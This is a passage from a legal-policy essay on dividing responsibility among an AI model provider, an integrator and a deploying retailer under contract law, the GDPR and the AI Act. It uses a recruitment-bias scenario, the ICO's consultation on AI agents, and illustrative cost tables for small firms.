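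Schnurr wants official guidance on how to divide responsibility between an agent's provider and the organisation in whose systems it acts. He also describes how the same problem can arise more slowly, when HR employees use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, and then rank the candidates by hand. The assistant's supplier may not notice such uses, especially if it has thousands of customers.

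The cause is harder to find when several agents work together. Schnurr's paper on information sharing describes a financial adviser made up of agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. Their interaction can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone. In C's case, one agent might extract dates from CVs and another might treat the most recent graduates as the easiest to schedule. Together they would disadvantage older applicants, although neither supplier had built a ranking tool.

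In *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026), the UK government asked for evidence on whether the definitions of controller and processor would remain fit for purpose. It also asked how organisations define, control and prove the authority delegated to agents.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests across six themes, including five requests on accountability. One is about what developers should tell deployers so that the companies can set out their roles. Others cover logs that show which agent did what and cannot be secretly altered, and summaries of what an agent did with whose data.

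Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the answers will inform the ICO's planned statutory code, which the ICO would take into account in enforcement. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". This means C can't blame the agent, but it doesn't settle how C and B should share responsibility.

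The questions about authority seem more promising than a search for whoever had the purpose in mind. A good log would show that C's IT department gave the agent access to the applications folder in March, that the manager asked for eight interviews, and that B's default settings let the agent send invitations without approval. A regulator could then hold C responsible for the access it granted and B for the missing approval step. The ICO has said that the data and tools an agent can reach affect how the law applies. Regulators would still need a way to hold B responsible under current law, because an unsafe default is not a purpose of processing.

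### How the methods score

| Criterion | Contract | GDPR test | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties fall on a company able to prevent the harm | Good when C causes it, poor otherwise | Good for reuse of CVs, weak for faults in the model | Good for testing the tool, weak for reuse of CVs |
| No gap | Applicants have no rights under it | No roles where there are no personal data | Unclear for agents; few duties outside high-risk uses |
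| Drafting can't shift the role | Fails | Mostly passes | Partly passes, since B writes the purpose and the first assessment |
| Predictable | Good | Poor in close cases | Fair, once guidelines appear |
| Redress for injured people | None | Good, if a controller or processor is liable | None directly |

The GDPR test and the AI Act have different gaps, so an applicant needs both. Even with both, she would lack a clear claim against A for the bias.

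The factual test does worst when no personal data are involved. Suppose B's product also forecasts how many Christmas staff each shop needs, using anonymous sales figures. A's new model version makes the forecasts far too low, and C loses €300,000 in sales. The GDPR gives nobody a role, and the AI Act probably doesn't treat such forecasts as high-risk. If B broke its contract, the contract gives C this much:

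€300,000 − €100,000 = €200,000 left with C

The contract gives C poor terms, but without it C would have nothing. Many business uses of AI involve no personal data, so a role test limited to personal data can't replace a contract for them.

The factual test also doesn't help B much before B signs. B can read the cap in A's terms, but it can't look up whether A will count as a joint controller of the ranking. A lawyer who followed the ICO would answer differently from one who followed IMY. If B is deciding now whether to insure against the model's biases, it would be wise to assume that A will not pay.

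### A label that anyone can challenge

One way to combine the methods is to treat the contractual label as a rebuttable presumption, which holds until someone proves it wrong. The EDPB already comes close to this, since it lets an authority follow a contract that nobody has reason to doubt. A formal presumption would mainly settle who bears the burden of proof.

Whether the rule is useful depends on who has to disprove the label. If applicants had to, they would need A's terms with B, which they have never seen, and A's training records, which nobody will show them. The presumption would therefore protect the vendors that wrote the labels.

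A better version would suspend the contractual label and make the vendor justify it in certain cases. These might be when the vendor has a right to use customers' data for its own purposes, or when it refuses to tell customers how the system works. A's clause on improving its services would be enough. A would then have to prove that it had not trained on the CVs, and it has the records to do so. Employment law offers a precedent. In an AI supply chain, the contract at least gives a starting point for deciding which company to presume responsible.

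The presumption would do much less about the bias against older applicants. C really is the controller of the ranking, so nothing rebuts the label. A presumption about causes would probably help rejected applicants more than one about roles, because they have to prove what caused their low scores. Under the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, as Teichmann explains, a court would have presumed that a company's breach of an AI Act duty caused the harm if the duty was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Teichmann describes the proposal as not yet enacted, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

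*Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, by the law firm Cripps, broadly agrees with the ICO's 2024 analysis but argues for a new kind of controller specific to generative AI. This category could give A fixed duties for the model without anyone having to prove that A shared C's purpose. But vendors would then dispute whether their products were generative AI.

### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

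Teichmann proposes four criteria for dividing duties under the AI Act: who controls the system, who can foresee harm, who benefits economically, and who can do something about the harm. The table applies these criteria to the five events.

| Event | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against older applicants | A over training; B over the choice of model | A in general; B and C for recruitment | A, B and C | A to repair; B to test |
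| New model version | A | A and B | A, B and C | A to give notice; B to test |
| Lower cut-off and promotions | C | C | Mainly C | C |
| CVs as training data | A | A | A | A |
| Ranking by an agent | B over default powers; C over access | B and C in part | Mainly C | B and C |

The criteria agree with each other and with the GDPR test in easy cases, but in harder ones they point to several companies at once. Benefit is the least useful criterion because nearly everyone in a supply chain earns or saves money. Teichmann himself observes that the provider, the integrator and the deployer all gain from an accurate system. The GDPR's narrower question of whether a vendor wants something beyond its fee distinguishes between the companies much better.

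For doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the aspect in question and can deal with it. This works well for assigning tasks, because no party has to do another's work. A should correct the bias in its model, B should test for it in recruitment, and C should watch what happens to real applicants.

It works less well for dividing money. One judge might stress control and make A pay 60% of a €2 million loss, or €1.2 million. Another might stress that B knew the tool was for recruitment and make A pay 30%, or €600,000. Lawmakers could narrow the range by ranking the criteria, but any fixed ranking will suit some faults and not others.

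### What the rules would cost small firms

Suppose B has 40 customers, its lawyer charges €200 an hour, and a technical expert's report costs €25,000. The hours in the table are invented to illustrate what drives the costs.

| Rule | Work for B | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 10 hours to adopt standard terms | €2,000 |
| Factual test for every customer | 5 hours × 40 customers | €40,000 |
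| Factual test where 36 customers use the same set-up | 5 hours × 5 assessments | €5,000 |
| Label as a presumption | Standard terms, plus 60 hours for each dispute | €2,000, plus €12,000 per dispute |
| Four criteria | Standard terms, plus 60 hours and an expert for each dispute | €2,000, plus €37,000 per dispute |

The factual test takes little work to apply if B sells one standard product, but a lot if B adapts the tool to each customer. A presumption takes little work until someone challenges it. The four criteria take the most work in a dispute, because control and capability are partly technical questions that a lawyer can't answer alone.

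A rule that makes vendors justify their labels would also apply to B, which has fewer people to keep records than A. But B could answer most questions with dated copies of its instructions, settings and contracts. Teichmann notes that the AI Act assigns duties by role but allows some simplification for smaller developers. Small size is a reasonable ground for shorter forms but a weak one for less testing, since a biased tool harms an applicant just as much if a firm of fifteen people made it.

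A small retailer in C's position would gain most from putting the burden on vendors. With five shops and no lawyer, it would never collect enough evidence to challenge A's label, but it could cite a sentence in A's terms.

The caps can cost B far more than even the most expensive rule in the table. In the redress example, B's loss rises from €400,000 to €1.7 million if applicants sue it and A's cap holds. The extra €1.3 million would pay for about 35 disputes at €37,000 each. A small firm that can negotiate only one change to A's terms should therefore ask A to lift the cap for damage that A causes by using the data for itself.
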